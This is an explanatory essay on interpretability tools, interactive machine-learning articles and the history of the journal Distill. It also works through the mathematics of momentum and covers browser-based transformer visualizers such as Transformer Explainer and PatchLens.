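A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses sparse features to predict an MLP block's output from its input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a version whose features can write to several later layers. They substituted it for the MLP blocks of an 18-layer language model and drew the connections between active features as an attribution graph.

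In one example, the model completed the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at a probability of 65 per cent. The graph had two main paths. One led from "plays" and "sport" to features that raised the scores for sports in general, including football. The other led from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to features for basketball, which raised the score for "basketball" and lowered it for "football". Suppressing the features at the start of either path greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had less effect on the other path, as expected from the graph.

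This is closer to the lesson than Google DeepMind's results were, because one early feature recognises the pair "Michael Jordan". But that feature belongs to the transcoder and is not a neuron of the model. Several other features were still mixtures, including one that responded to Michael Jordan but more strongly to the word "synergy". The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot show why the model attended to the name.

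The largest transcoder gave the same top prediction as the original model for only 50 per cent of a varied set of texts, chosen to exclude the easiest predictions. Ameisen and colleagues correct for such errors when they study a particular text, but the corrected model could still reach the same output through a different mechanism. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* confirmed that the method finds interesting structure, but found hints that different sparse models break up the same computation differently. Anthropic's *Open source circuit tracing* released the tools and put example graphs on the website Neuronpedia, so readers can explore this themselves.

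Some researchers have returned to studying neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tracing a computation through MLP neurons takes no more units than tracing it through sparse autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. These neurons may still be polysemantic, because a neuron can matter to one task and also have other uses.

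Researchers can also change training to produce neurons more like the one in the lesson. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models in which most weights must be zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Many neurons in these models' circuits correspond to natural concepts. But the models are less capable for their size, and an accompanying post says they are so expensive to train that developers will probably never build leading models this way.

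## Interactive articles and what they cost to make

A video shows only the cases its maker chose. For instance, anyone who doubted the plot of 10,000 nearly perpendicular vectors in *How might LLMs store facts* had to rerun the calculation. An explorable explanation is an article that lets readers test its ideas by changing assumptions in the figures and immediately seeing the consequences.

### From Victor's essay to Distill

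The idea of the interactive article is older than the term. Red Blob Games, a website of interactive tutorials, quotes a 2009 description by computer scientist Alan Kay's team of the "active essay", which combined text, pieces of code and live simulations in one narrative.

*Explorable Explanations*, by the designer Bret Victor (2011), uses as its example a proposal to fund California's state parks by adding $18 to car owners' annual registration bills. The reader can change the amount, who pays it and who gets into the parks free, and the next paragraph updates to show the parks' new budget and number of visits. A spreadsheet could do the same calculations, but Victor wanted an author to interpret the results and guide the reader. The text also had to make sense to readers who never used the controls.

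Another of Victor's examples is a textbook description of a digital audio filter, with a formula for its cutoff frequency. The formula is only an approximation. By changing the settings, the reader can see where it works well and where the frequency it gives drifts away from the actual peak in the filter's response.

In a 2024 postscript, Victor says people now use the term for almost any article with interactive pictures. He had meant "a written argument whose assertions are backed by explorable computational models", so that a sceptical reader could rebut the argument by changing the model. Most of the articles that followed are tutorials instead.

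In a post also called *Explorable Explanations*, Nicky Case (2014) reported on a 20-person workshop that collected design patterns for such articles. That December, Case and Vi Hart released *Parable of the Polygons*, in which the reader changes how many similar neighbours each shape needs to stay put and watches the neighbourhood segregate. It has had more than 3 million plays, according to *Nicky Case's Resume, I Guess*. Chris Olah's blog posts from the same year applied similar techniques to machine learning. In *Visualizing MNIST*, for example, readers can run several methods for arranging handwritten digits on a flat map.

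Olah and Shan Carter then founded Distill to give this kind of work a journal. Y Combinator, the start-up investor, said in 2017 that readers of an ideal Distill article could "change models, try out different hypotheses, and immediately see what happens". Few articles about neural networks go that far, and most only have sliders for a few numbers in a model that the author has fixed.

### A worked example: momentum

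Goh (2017), in *Why Momentum Really Works*, one of Distill's early articles, explains a common improvement to gradient descent. Plain gradient descent uses only the current gradient, while momentum also keeps part of the previous step:

z ← βz + gradient  
w ← w − αz

Here w is the weights and z is a running total of past gradients. α is the step size, also called the learning rate, and the momentum β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old total remains at each step. With β = 0, the method is plain gradient descent. With a higher β, z can build up like a ball gathering speed on a long slope. If the gradient stayed at 1 and β were 0.99, z would grow toward 100.

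The article opens with a picture of the algorithm's path across a loss surface and sliders for the step size α and the momentum β. To explain their effects, Goh uses a bowl-shaped loss and changes to the basis of its eigenvectors, where each direction evolves independently. In a direction with curvature λ, plain gradient descent multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αλ at every step, so it converges only if αλ is between 0 and 2. Momentum raises the upper limit to 2 + 2β. If λ = 1 and α = 2.1, plain gradient descent multiplies the error by −1.1 at each step and diverges. With the same α and β = 0.5, the error eventually shrinks to about 0.71 of its size per step.

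One of Goh's figures has three directions, with curvatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The steepest direction limits the step size, which makes progress in the shallowest one very slow. Goh's formulas for the best settings give:

| | α | β | Long-run factor per step | Steps until all three errors are below a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 1.98 | 0 | 0.980 | 346 |
| Momentum | 3.31 | 0.67 | 0.818 | 58 |

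If κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, the factor is (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) without momentum and (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) with it. Momentum therefore helps most when the curvatures are very different.

More momentum is not always better, as another figure shows by comparing the algorithm to a weight on a spring. The reader changes β and watches the path of the weight's speed and position over 150 steps. For αλ = 0.04, the results would be:

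| β | Long-run factor per step | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | Slow, steady approach |
| 0.64 | 0.80 | Fastest approach |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | Oscillation that dies away |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | Long oscillation, slower than no momentum at all |

The best value is (1 − √(αλ))², which is 0.64 here.

Lecture slides from the University of Toronto reproduce the spring figure as a still image, so students can see the paths for the values shown but cannot search for the β at which the oscillation begins. A static figure can still give the numbers. The second table above contains the main result, and the article itself has a map of the convergence rate for every combination of settings. Only the interactive version lets readers predict what will happen at settings they choose themselves and test the prediction at once.

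Even a correct figure is limited by the model it shows. Real loss surfaces are more complex than simple bowls, and training normally estimates the gradient from small random batches. Goh explains that stronger momentum compounds the errors in these estimates, and shows this in a separate figure.

### The argument of "Research Debt"

Olah and Carter (2017), in *Research Debt*, argue that researchers make their fields needlessly hard to learn. They call this research debt, after the technical debt that programmers build up when they write code quickly and leave problems for later. It includes poor explanations, ideas that nobody has fully digested, bad notation and too many papers to sort through. They call the remedy distillation.

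Their main argument is that an author explains an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. Suppose an author spends 100 extra hours on an explanation that saves each reader half an hour. With 200 readers, the time saved equals the time spent, and with 10,000 readers the explanation saves 4,900 hours overall. Olah's average post had more than 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save nearly 28 hours in total.

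Authors do all the work of making an interactive article, but a researcher's career depends mostly on new results. Olah and Carter think explaining does not count as a real research contribution, so those who want to do it have no career path and few places to learn. They see this as a larger problem than researchers making their work look difficult on purpose, which they doubt many do. Researchers also can't simply hand the job to someone less skilled, because a good explanation often changes the idea and can take as much understanding as the original discovery.

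Distill was meant to change these incentives. It registered its articles with the usual scholarly indexes so authors could get academic credit, and it offered $10,000 prizes for outstanding explanations. According to its home page, researchers often have to write a conventional "proxy" paper to get credit for other kinds of work, which adds to the effort.

The essay relies on its authors' experience and does not measure how much time researchers lose to research debt. Its argument about incentives is still convincing and has spread to AI safety. In *Distillation & Pedagogy*, a wiki page on the AI Alignment Forum, Raemon quotes the essay and says that a research community needs to help newcomers learn existing ideas as well as discover new ones. Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) adds that many technical papers still justify their claims with unexplained benchmarks.

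### Design, testing and upkeep

Goh is the only named author of the momentum article, but he thanks eleven individuals, including an anonymous reviewer. Carter completely redesigned many of the interactive figures and made the page run faster, while Olah edited everything from the structure to the alignment of the equations. The anonymous reviewer found two significant errors, and a reader later found another.

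Most authors do not have such help. Conlen (2021), in *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, draws on an analysis of sixty articles and compares the work to building a website. He says it often takes much longer than writing a static article or even an academic paper, though his only evidence is the number of saved changes to one Distill article. An author needs to write, design and program well, or find people who can. When Conlen and a colleague started an interactive magazine, *The Parametric Press*, they accepted ideas instead of finished pieces and worked with the authors for four months to produce five articles.

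Better software can remove some of the programming. Conlen developed Idyll, a language that lets authors add ready-made controls to a text, and then Fidyll, which reduces the non-text markup by a further 80 to 90 per cent. With either tool, authors still have to decide which quantities readers should be able to adjust with a slider.

Each figure also has to work on phones and computers with different browsers and screen sizes. In The Mario Blog, the news graphics editor Martin Stabe calls writing and testing custom code for all of them "a slow and expensive undertaking", and his team tries every other option first. Providing alternatives for readers who cannot see an animation or hear a sound adds more work.

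Interactive articles can need maintenance after publication, because changes to browsers or code libraries can break a figure within a few years. A PDF from 2011 will normally still open. Some readers may encounter a fault much sooner. In Conlen's logs for an article on tuning a guitar, one group of readers tried the on-screen guitar and apparently did nothing else on the page. He suspects the cause was a bug involving Chrome's audio system, which other readers had reported. For every article, *The Parametric Press* offers an archived copy that works without the original website, but a future browser still has to run the old code.

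### How many readers use the controls

Gregor Aisch, who helped make some of the *New York Times*'s interactive graphics, found that about 15 per cent of readers clicked one prominent button in a couple of the paper's graphics from 2015. Designers often repeat his number as a claim that 85 per cent of *Times* readers ignore interactive graphics. Aisch corrects that claim in *In Defense of Interactive Graphics*. The readers who didn't click may still have studied the graphic.

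Conlen's data are more informative because he recorded whole visits to three articles. The figures for time and use are for desktop readers:

| Article | Visits, all devices | Median time | Reached the end | Use of controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beat Basics*, on musical rhythm | 10,000 | 86 seconds | 73% | 85% played a rhythm |
| *The Beginner's Guide to Dimensionality Reduction* | 7,055 | 116 seconds | 76% | About 45% opened details of the algorithms |
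| *How To: Tune a Guitar* | 55,193 | 78 seconds | 45% | 23% tuned all six strings, 14% played an example of beat frequencies and 2% adjusted it |

Controls at the centre of an article get more use than optional extras. The 85 per cent figure probably overstates deliberate use, though, because readers could play a rhythm just by moving the mouse over it. Phone readers spent a quarter to a half as long on the page as other readers, partly because some features did not work on phones.

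The dimensionality article has the most direct evidence on Victor's idea. Its slider changed how a map arranged a set of artworks, and readers could point at an artwork to inspect it. The median reader never touched the slider. Many who used it dragged it all the way to the other end, and only about 5 per cent of readers went back and forth between moving it and inspecting the artworks. Most readers who changed the assumption therefore seem to have paid little attention to the consequence, although some may have noticed changes just by looking, which the logs could not record. Finding out whether using the controls improves learning would require testing learners.

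Even a few active readers can be valuable. Aisch's team added pop-up labels with party names and vote shares to a chart of elections in 20 European countries. Readers used them to check the data and found so many mistakes that the team had to publish a record number of corrections. This kind of checking is close to what Victor wanted. It is also a good reason to put the essential point in the text and leave the controls for people who want to investigate.

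### What AI coding tools change

Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs, came into wide use in 2025. An author can now describe a chart with sliders in writing and have an agent build a working version, adapt it to phones or replace an outdated library. Authors therefore need much less programming skill. The time saved on a whole article is uncertain because there seem to be no published comparisons of similar articles made with and without agents.

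Designing the explanation remains difficult. Willison (2026) praises Sam Rose's interactive essay on quantization, a way to store a language model's numbers less precisely to save memory. He says the essay includes the best visual explanation he has seen of how computers represent decimal numbers. Finding such a picture takes knowledge of the subject and of what confuses readers. In *how i make an explorable explanation*, Case describes the usual process as "a lot of backtracking and wrong turns". With agents, an author should be able to try a figure and discard it without losing days of programming.

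The most important remaining work is checking that the figure is correct. Wrong mathematics is harder to notice than a broken button because the figure can still run smoothly and look convincing. Sanderson's plot of 10,000 vectors did both, even though its result was impossible.

The momentum article still contains an error that could cause this. When the algorithm oscillates, a footnote gives the long-run factor per step as 2√β, but the correct value is √β. An agent that used the footnote to draw a figure for β = 0.81 would get 1.8 instead of 0.9, and the figure would show the algorithm diverging when it converges. An author would probably notice that. For β = 0.16, the agent would get 0.8 instead of 0.4, which looks reasonable. The Toronto slides make a different mistake on the same topic, assigning complex eigenvalues to the directions that settle without oscillating, when these have real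 ones.

An agent can write tests for such errors, but a test that uses the same wrong formula will pass. A better test runs the two-line update rule for several hundred steps and checks whether the error shrinks at the rate shown in the figure. The author can also check that β = 0 reproduces plain gradient descent and that the algorithm starts to diverge when αλ reaches 2 + 2β. These tests take little time to run, but the author has to understand the mathematics well enough to ask for them.

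## Why Distill stopped publishing

Distill, the journal that Chris Olah and Shan Carter founded to win academic credit for interactive articles, lasted about five years. Both founders worked at Google Brain, Google's AI research group. *Distill: Supporting Clarity in Machine Learning* (Carter and Olah, 2017) announced the formal launch in March 2017. It named OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research as partners but called the journal "an independent organization".

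Olah gave more personal reasons when moving from a blog to the journal. Readers had opened the blog's articles more than two million times, and most articles had taken 50 to 200 hours to write, according to a farewell post by colah (2017), Olah's online name. Even so, Olah often felt that this work was not quite legitimate. Olah also wanted a neutral place to publish joint work, since the owner of a personal blog gets most of the credit.

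### How the journal worked

Authors wrote each article as a web page and stored it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An editor took one to four weeks to decide whether it suited the journal, and peer review took another one to three months. Distill told authors that reviewers judged whether an article advanced the research community's discussion, communicated outstandingly well and reported its results honestly. The editors warned that writing and illustrating an article often took more than 100 hours.

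Authors also took a risk with their careers. Distill rejected work that was substantially the same as a paper published elsewhere, because the editors did not want Distill articles to look like blog posts for the real publication. A researcher with new results therefore had to give up publishing them in a conventional paper without knowing whether a future employer would value the Distill article as highly.

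Distill had a $125,000 fund to award $10,000 prizes for good explanations published anywhere. The donors were Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* lists its $25,000 grant under risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy expected a culture of fully understanding machine learning systems to make undesirable side effects less likely.

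The prize attracted 59 submissions, some of them lecture series many hours long, and the editors had no good way to evaluate them. They had still not chosen a winner by August 2018, and they seem never to have announced one.

The editorial *Distill Update 2018* (Distill, 2018) reported that the journal's 12 papers had drawn more than a million readers and 2.9 million views, and averaged 23 citations each. That citation average would place Distill in the top 2 per cent of academic journals, though the editors admitted that a journal with so few papers can more easily publish mostly influential ones. Some articles linked to notebooks, web pages where readers could run and change the code behind a figure. More than 6,000 people, about 3 per cent of those articles' readers, opened one.

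### Doubts about its independence

Two months before that editorial, Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, questioned in The Scholarly Kitchen whether Distill was a real journal (*Has Google Become a Journal Publisher*, 2018). He counted 26 authors, 21 of whom worked at Google. Google also owned the web domain, and Anderson found no sign that Distill was a separate legal entity. He called it "tempting" to dismiss Distill as a corporate vanity journal.

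Anderson's claim that 12 of the 26 authors had been editors is misleading, because the 12 are only three people. Anderson counted Olah six times and Carter five times, once for each article, and also counted Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor only after publishing his article. The Google total may also count people more than once. The complaint is still reasonable, because Olah had co-written six of the ten articles published by then.

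Under Distill's rules, editors could not handle their own papers. An outside researcher had to act as editor instead, but from 2018 Distill's editors chose that researcher. Anderson recommended separating the journal from Google and adding an editorial board and a layer of management.

The blogger Stephen Downes replied that people already took Distill seriously and that scholarly publishers were the ones who needed to adapt. The readership and citation figures support his first point. But the founders had hoped a journal would help authors' careers, and an article with many readers may still not help its author get a job.

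### The editors' case for stopping

On 2 July 2021, *Distill Hiatus* (Distill, 2021) announced a one-year break and warned that it might become indefinite, which it has. The founders had expected academic credit from a journal to lead researchers to make more interactive articles.

After four years, the editors no longer believed this. In their experience, more liberal institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and a journal like Distill did not persuade the conservative ones. They also decided that the main obstacles for authors were the amount of work and the unusual mix of scientific and design skills required, rather than the lack of a venue.

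The claim about institutions rests on the editors' impressions, since they cite no survey of universities or hiring committees. Their claim about effort is more convincing because they had done much of the work themselves. In 2018 they estimated that mentoring could take 20 to 80 hours per article. At that rate, mentoring 12 articles would take 6 to 24 weeks of full-time work, and the editors were volunteers with other jobs. They removed mentoring from the official review process that year, but articles continued to need significant help.

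Editors spent 50 hours or more improving the diagrams and writing of some early articles, an effort they compare to writing a short article of their own. Much of their advice came too late because authors had settled an article's basic structure before submitting it.

Mentoring also made it harder to judge articles fairly. An editor who has spent 50 hours on someone's article has a stake in it, and rejecting it wastes both people's work. Some authors offered to make their editor a co-author, which would have been a fair reward but would have prevented the editor from judging the article independently.

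The editors' own articles caused a similar problem. Few people were both interested in this kind of work and able to do it, so the editors were among the journal's most productive authors. Critics saw this as a sign of corruption, and the editors avoided publishing several of their own articles as a result, even though they thought readers would value them. This is their best argument against the journal format, because the format was keeping the kind of work it was meant to encourage from being published.

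Several volunteers burned out. The editors blame this partly on conflicting goals and partly on standards they could not meet, which left them with a constant sense of falling short.

The editors considered continuing with less editing, but reviews had already become slow and much like those of an ordinary journal, and they doubted that such reviews were worth authors' time. They also worried that running Distill half-heartedly would discourage others from starting something better. They decided not to hand it over because they thought much of its value came from an idiosyncratic vision, which they wanted to preserve.

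The least convincing part of the case is the decision not to hand the journal over to new editors. They might have changed its character, but that does not mean they would have run it badly. The statement does not discuss paying editors, the most obvious remedy for overworked volunteers. Payment would not have solved the conflict between mentoring authors and judging them, but separate people could have done the two jobs.

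### Testing the diagnosis against later venues

Readers can check the editors' reasoning against other outlets. VISxAI is an annual workshop on explaining AI through visualization, held at the IEEE VIS conference. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, has had a track for blog posts since 2022. Anthropic publishes interpretability research on a site called the Transformer Circuits Thread. The table's data on Distill's output come from *Distill 2019* and *Distill 2021*, two lists in ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine learning papers.

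| Outlet | Output | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distill | 8 papers in 2019, 10 in 2021 | Closed to submissions |
| VISxAI | 12 interactive pieces in 2024 | Ninth workshop scheduled for 9 November |
| ICLR blog track | 20 posts in 2022, 48 in 2025, 56 in 2026 | Fifth edition published in April |
| Transformer Circuits Thread | Long articles and short updates | Still publishing in June |

The ICLR track is the most useful test because it offers academic credit for much less work. Accepted posts go through peer review and can be presented as posters at the conference. The organisers say they want to avoid "heavily engineered, professionally-made blog posts" and give Distill's 100 hours as an example.

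The first edition had more than 60 submissions, according to ICLR, and ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts* reports 96 for 2025. But few of the posts resemble Distill articles. Most are written surveys, tutorials and critiques, and only one of the 56 summaries on the list from ICLR (2026) describes its post as interactive.

This supports the editors' view that effort limits the supply of interactive articles. It also suggests that they abandoned their original theory too completely, because a recognised venue may well encourage explanations that take little effort to produce. The evidence is limited, since ICLR has more prestige than a new journal and the field has grown. The ICLR organisers still write that blog posts get less recognition than standard publications, but they have repeated that sentence for years, so it is weak evidence of whether institutions have changed their minds.

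VISxAI requires articles to be visual and interactive, and it has kept going without Distill's intensive mentoring. IEEE VIS included the 2026 workshop in its programme for Boston. The *7th Workshop on Visualization for AI Explainability* (2024) still lists a "Distill-style blog post" as one possible format. The workshop is not really a successor to Distill, since it began in 2018, and *A Visual Exploration of Gaussian Processes* appeared there that year before Distill published it in 2019. Twelve pieces is slightly more than Distill published in either year in the table, but still a small number, as one would expect if few people can make them.

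The Transformer Circuits Thread shows that interpretability research can be influential without a journal. Elhage and colleagues published their 2021 framework for transformers there. But the researchers can do this work as part of their jobs at Anthropic, unlike the volunteers at Distill. The site also lacks the neutrality that Olah wanted in 2017, because it belongs to one company.

Its standards vary by type of article. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". Learners who come from Distill should check which type they are reading.

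Authors can also publish independently with Distill's open-source template. The hiatus statement recommends this for most articles and cites David Ha and collaborators, who published their world models article on its own website. Nobody seems to have counted how many others have done the same. If effort is the main obstacle, coding agents should lead to more new interactive articles than another journal would, at least from authors who already know what they want to show.

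### Which articles to trust, and who corrects them

Distill's articles are still online. The editors also finished reviewing articles already in progress, so *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) could still come out two months after the announcement.

Articles about mathematics or about one particular network have generally aged better than those about the state of a field:

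| Article | What is still useful | What to know before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017) | The analysis of momentum on bowl-shaped losses | The footnote with 2√β should have √β |
| *Feature Visualization* (2017) | The method for generating images | Geirhos and colleagues found that the network processes such images unlike photographs in most layers |
| *Curve Detectors* (2020) and *Curve Circuits* (2021) | The measurements of InceptionV1 | Gorton later found more curve detectors by looking at directions instead of neurons |
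| *Attention and Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) | The idea of reading from several places with softmax weights | It predates the transformer |
| *Open Questions About Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) | A record of what researchers wanted to know then | Diffusion models have largely replaced these networks for generating images |

The last row shows how quickly a field's research topics can change. Nine of the 56 ICLR posts from 2026 are about diffusion or closely related flow models, and none is mainly about generative adversarial networks.

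Distill handled corrections well while it was active. Readers could report a problem publicly on GitHub, and if the author did not deal with a serious one, the moderators could display it in the article's margin. For the paper on adversarial examples by Ilyas and colleagues, the journal also published a discussion between the paper's authors and other researchers. The editors found that reviewers put far more effort into such discussions than into routine reviews.

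The site still invites readers to report mistakes on GitHub, but reports may go unaddressed. The error in the momentum article, for instance, is still there. Many corrections now appear only in later papers, which someone reading the original article may never see. The licence allows anyone to publish a corrected version with credit to the authors, but this would not change the page that most readers find.

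Authors who are still publishing can revisit their own work more easily. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah reconsidered the 2021 transformer framework in terms of features. Anyone learning from that framework would benefit from reading the newer note as well.

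## Transformer visualizers that run in a browser

A visualizer displays the numbers inside a working network and lets the user decide what to look at, whereas Distill's articles lead the reader through an explanation in a fixed order. One of the most popular visualizers is Transformer Explainer, a free web page that runs a real language model on the user's own text. In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2025) reported 125,000 users, and Georgia Tech's *Transformer Explainer Shows How AI is More Math than Human* reported more than 563,000 in March 2026. These counts don't measure how many people worked through the whole explanation.

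### One prompt through Transformer Explainer

The page runs GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters and is the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019. In a longer paper, also called *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe converting the model to ONNX, a format that can run in a browser. The browser downloads the weights on the first visit and stores them. Five example prompts have precomputed results, so people with slow connections can start before the download finishes.

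A flow diagram runs from the text on the left to the predictions on the right, with wider bands for longer vectors. For the prompt "Data visualization empowers", it covers these steps:

1. GPT-2 splits the text into four tokens, "Data", " visualization", " em" and "powers". Clicking on the embedding shows each token's vector of 768 numbers, a second vector for its position, and their sum.
2. The attention block computes queries, keys and values and divides them among 12 heads, with 64 numbers each per token. Clicking on a head's attention pattern animates the dot products, the scaling and masking, and the softmax. Of the 16 scores for this prompt, the mask removes six.
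3. The MLP block expands each vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers and reduces it to 768 again.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 in 11 more layers, each with its own weights.
5. The final vector for "powers" gives a score for each of the 50,257 possible next tokens. Another view shows how these scores become probabilities.

Three controls affect the last step. The program divides every score by the temperature, then keeps only some of the tokens. Top-k keeps the k highest-scoring tokens, while top-p keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. If only four tokens were possible, with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be:

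| Setting | Score 3 | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 86% | 12% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Temperature 2 | 46% | 28% | 17% | 10% |
| Temperature 1, top-k = 2 | 73% | 27% | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p = 0.9 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0 |

Temperature, often called a "creativity" control, makes unlikely tokens more or less likely but never changes the tokens' ranking by probability. It also affects how many tokens top-p keeps. With p = 0.9, the program keeps two of these tokens at temperature 0.5, three at 1 and all four at 2.

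The diagram shows one head in one layer at a time, so a user sees only one of the 144 attention patterns that GPT-2 small computes for a prompt. The first release showed only the first head of the first layer. Cho and colleagues added buttons for moving between heads and layers after instructors told them that the idea of many heads and layers remained abstract. The research tool in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) can show all the patterns in a single view, which is better for finding an unusual head but a poor starting point for a beginner.

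### What learners can change in other tools

TensorFlow Playground gives users much more control, but over a much smaller network. It trains a network in the browser to separate orange and blue points on a square, using their coordinates, x₁ and x₂. As Smilkov, Carter and colleagues explain in *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (2017), users can change the data, the inputs, the number of layers and neurons, the activation function, the learning rate and individual weights. Each neuron shows a small map of its output across the square, so users can watch simple boundaries combine into complicated ones.

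One of the Playground's data sets has a disc of one colour inside a ring of another. With x₁ and x₂ as inputs, a network without hidden layers can only draw a straight boundary. If the user adds x₁² and x₂² as inputs, the same network can compute 0.25 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive inside a circle of radius 0.5 and negative outside. Setting the learning rate to its maximum can make training fail completely. The Playground does not show the individual steps of backpropagation, and *NeuroViz* (2026) notes that interactive tools rarely do.

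CNN Explainer (2020), which shares some of its designers with Transformer Explainer, runs a small convolutional network that sorts pictures into ten categories. The learner can upload a picture and click on a neuron to see a grid of weights slide across it. *TransforLearn*, by Gao, Shao and colleagues, describes CNN Explainer as a way to help beginners connect the mathematics with the overall structure. This is easier with images than with text, because the activations in each layer are themselves pictures, while the strip of 768 coloured cells for the token "powers" does not look like anything recognisable.

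Brendan Bycroft's LLM Visualization shows every operation of a transformer in three dimensions, down to the numbers behind a single entry in a matrix product. Its model has only about 85,000 parameters, and its only task is to sort six letters alphabetically, as Hackaday's *An Animated Walkthrough Of How Large Language Models Work* (2024) describes. The learner can't change the letters. The page also draws GPT-2 and larger models to show their size, but SourcePulse's *llm-viz by bbycroft* notes that GPT-2's weights are not included. LLM Visualization is the best of these tools for following the arithmetic, though sorting letters reveals little about how a model handles language.

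Jay Alammar's illustrated posts have no controls. Alammar promises in *The Illustrated Transformer* to "oversimplify things a bit", and the drawings are easier to follow than a screen full of real values, but readers cannot check them by trying another example. In *The Illustrated GPT-2 (Visualizing Transformer Language Models)*, Alammar first writes that the mask gives future tokens a score of 0, and later that it sets their scores to −∞ before softmax. Only the second is right, because softmax would turn a score of 0 into a positive weight.

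Models that run in a browser have to be small. *AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) avoids this limit by showing recordings of larger open models, but only on inputs chosen in advance. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) runs large models on a remote server, so it works only while that server is available.

| Tool | What the learner can change | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|
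| TensorFlow Playground | Almost everything, including the weights | A tiny network, trained live on artificial data |
| CNN Explainer | The picture | A small image classifier, run live |
| Alammar's posts | Nothing | Mostly schematic drawings |
| LLM Visualization | The view, but not the input | A small letter-sorting transformer |
| Transformer Explainer | The text and the three sampling controls | GPT-2 small, run live |
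| AnimatedLLM | The choice of prepared example | Recordings of open language models |
| PatchLens | The text and the activations | Large open models, run on a server |

### Residual connections as thin lines

Transformer Explainer's diagram gives little space to the residual connections, which add each block's output to its input. Cho and colleagues draw them as lines, and mark layer normalisation, dropout and activation functions with dots. Hovering over a dot shows a short explanation with a link to more. The researchers consider all of these supporting mechanisms that stabilise the main computations in the attention and MLP blocks. Machine learning instructors had advised them that the extra mathematics could overwhelm beginners.

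Interpretability researchers have the opposite priority. Elhage and colleagues see the residual stream as the channel through which all the blocks communicate, which makes it the natural place to start. One path runs from a token's embedding to the output without passing through any block, and it helps the model learn common pairs of words, such as "Barack" and "Obama". Transformer Explainer shows this path using only the thin lines.

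Each attention and MLP block adds its output to the vector. The wide bands lead through these blocks, so a beginner may conclude that each block replaces the vector, as each layer does in the digit network. If the vector is (10, 0) and a block outputs (0, 1), the next block receives (10, 1), not (0, 1).

The instructors' advice is more convincing for layer normalisation than for residual connections. Before a vector enters a block, layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their equations too, because most of its effect can be merged into the neighbouring weights. Gao and colleagues give it its own view in TransforLearn, but their intended users already know some deep learning. A residual connection just adds two vectors, which is simpler than anything in the attention view.

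The MLP blocks also get less coverage than their size would suggest. They hold about 57 million of GPT-2 small's parameters, twice as many as the attention blocks. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the MLP is their only main topic without dedicated interactive elements. It was one of the weaker topics in their 90-person experiment.

### What the numbers leave unexplained

If an attention head gives a token a weight of 0.6, a visualizer can show the query, the key and their dot product. A learner cannot tell from these numbers whether the head is responding to the token's meaning, its position, or information that an earlier head copied there. The learner needs to compare many prompts to find out.

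Transformer Explainer is a good place to try this because it runs GPT-2 small, the model Wang and colleagues studied in their work on indirect objects. One of the name mover heads they found is head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero. A learner can type "John and Mary talked, then John thanked" and check whether this head attends to "Mary" from the last position. Changing "Mary" to "Anna" shows whether the prediction depends on the name. It cannot show which of the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks were responsible, and the page has no way to remove one.

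Lincroft and colleagues object that tools like this show how a transformer is built but not how it arrived at a particular prediction. PatchLens adds two research methods. The first, the logit lens, multiplies a vector from a middle layer by the matrix that normally produces the final scores. The result is a rough estimate of what the model would predict at that layer. This makes sense because all the blocks add to the same residual stream.

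Before building PatchLens, its developers held a workshop where philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens on Llama 3.1 8B. One student entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last one ranked "co" first, presumably as the start of "copilot". This might indicate a stereotype in the middle layers, but the student did not know how to draw a firm conclusion. As with a linear probe, the information could be present without affecting the answer.

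The second method, activation patching, tests this by copying a vector from one run of the model into another, as Meng and colleagues did in causal tracing. In their example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The user drags the layer-20 vector for "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into the same layer of the Colosseum prompt. The model then outputs "Paris", so that vector contains enough information to change the answer. The test doesn't show which component put the information there, because the vector is the sum of everything added up to that layer. Researchers repeat such tests over many layers, positions and prompts before drawing general conclusions.

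### GPT-2 and the models of 2026

Cho and colleagues chose GPT-2 because it is well known, fast, and similar in design to GPT-4 and later models. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design, so open models are better evidence of how much of GPT-2's design is still in use. GPT-2 is also small enough for learners to inspect directly. AI Engineer has a walkthrough that supplies GPT-2's weights as tables of numbers and runs the model in the browser.

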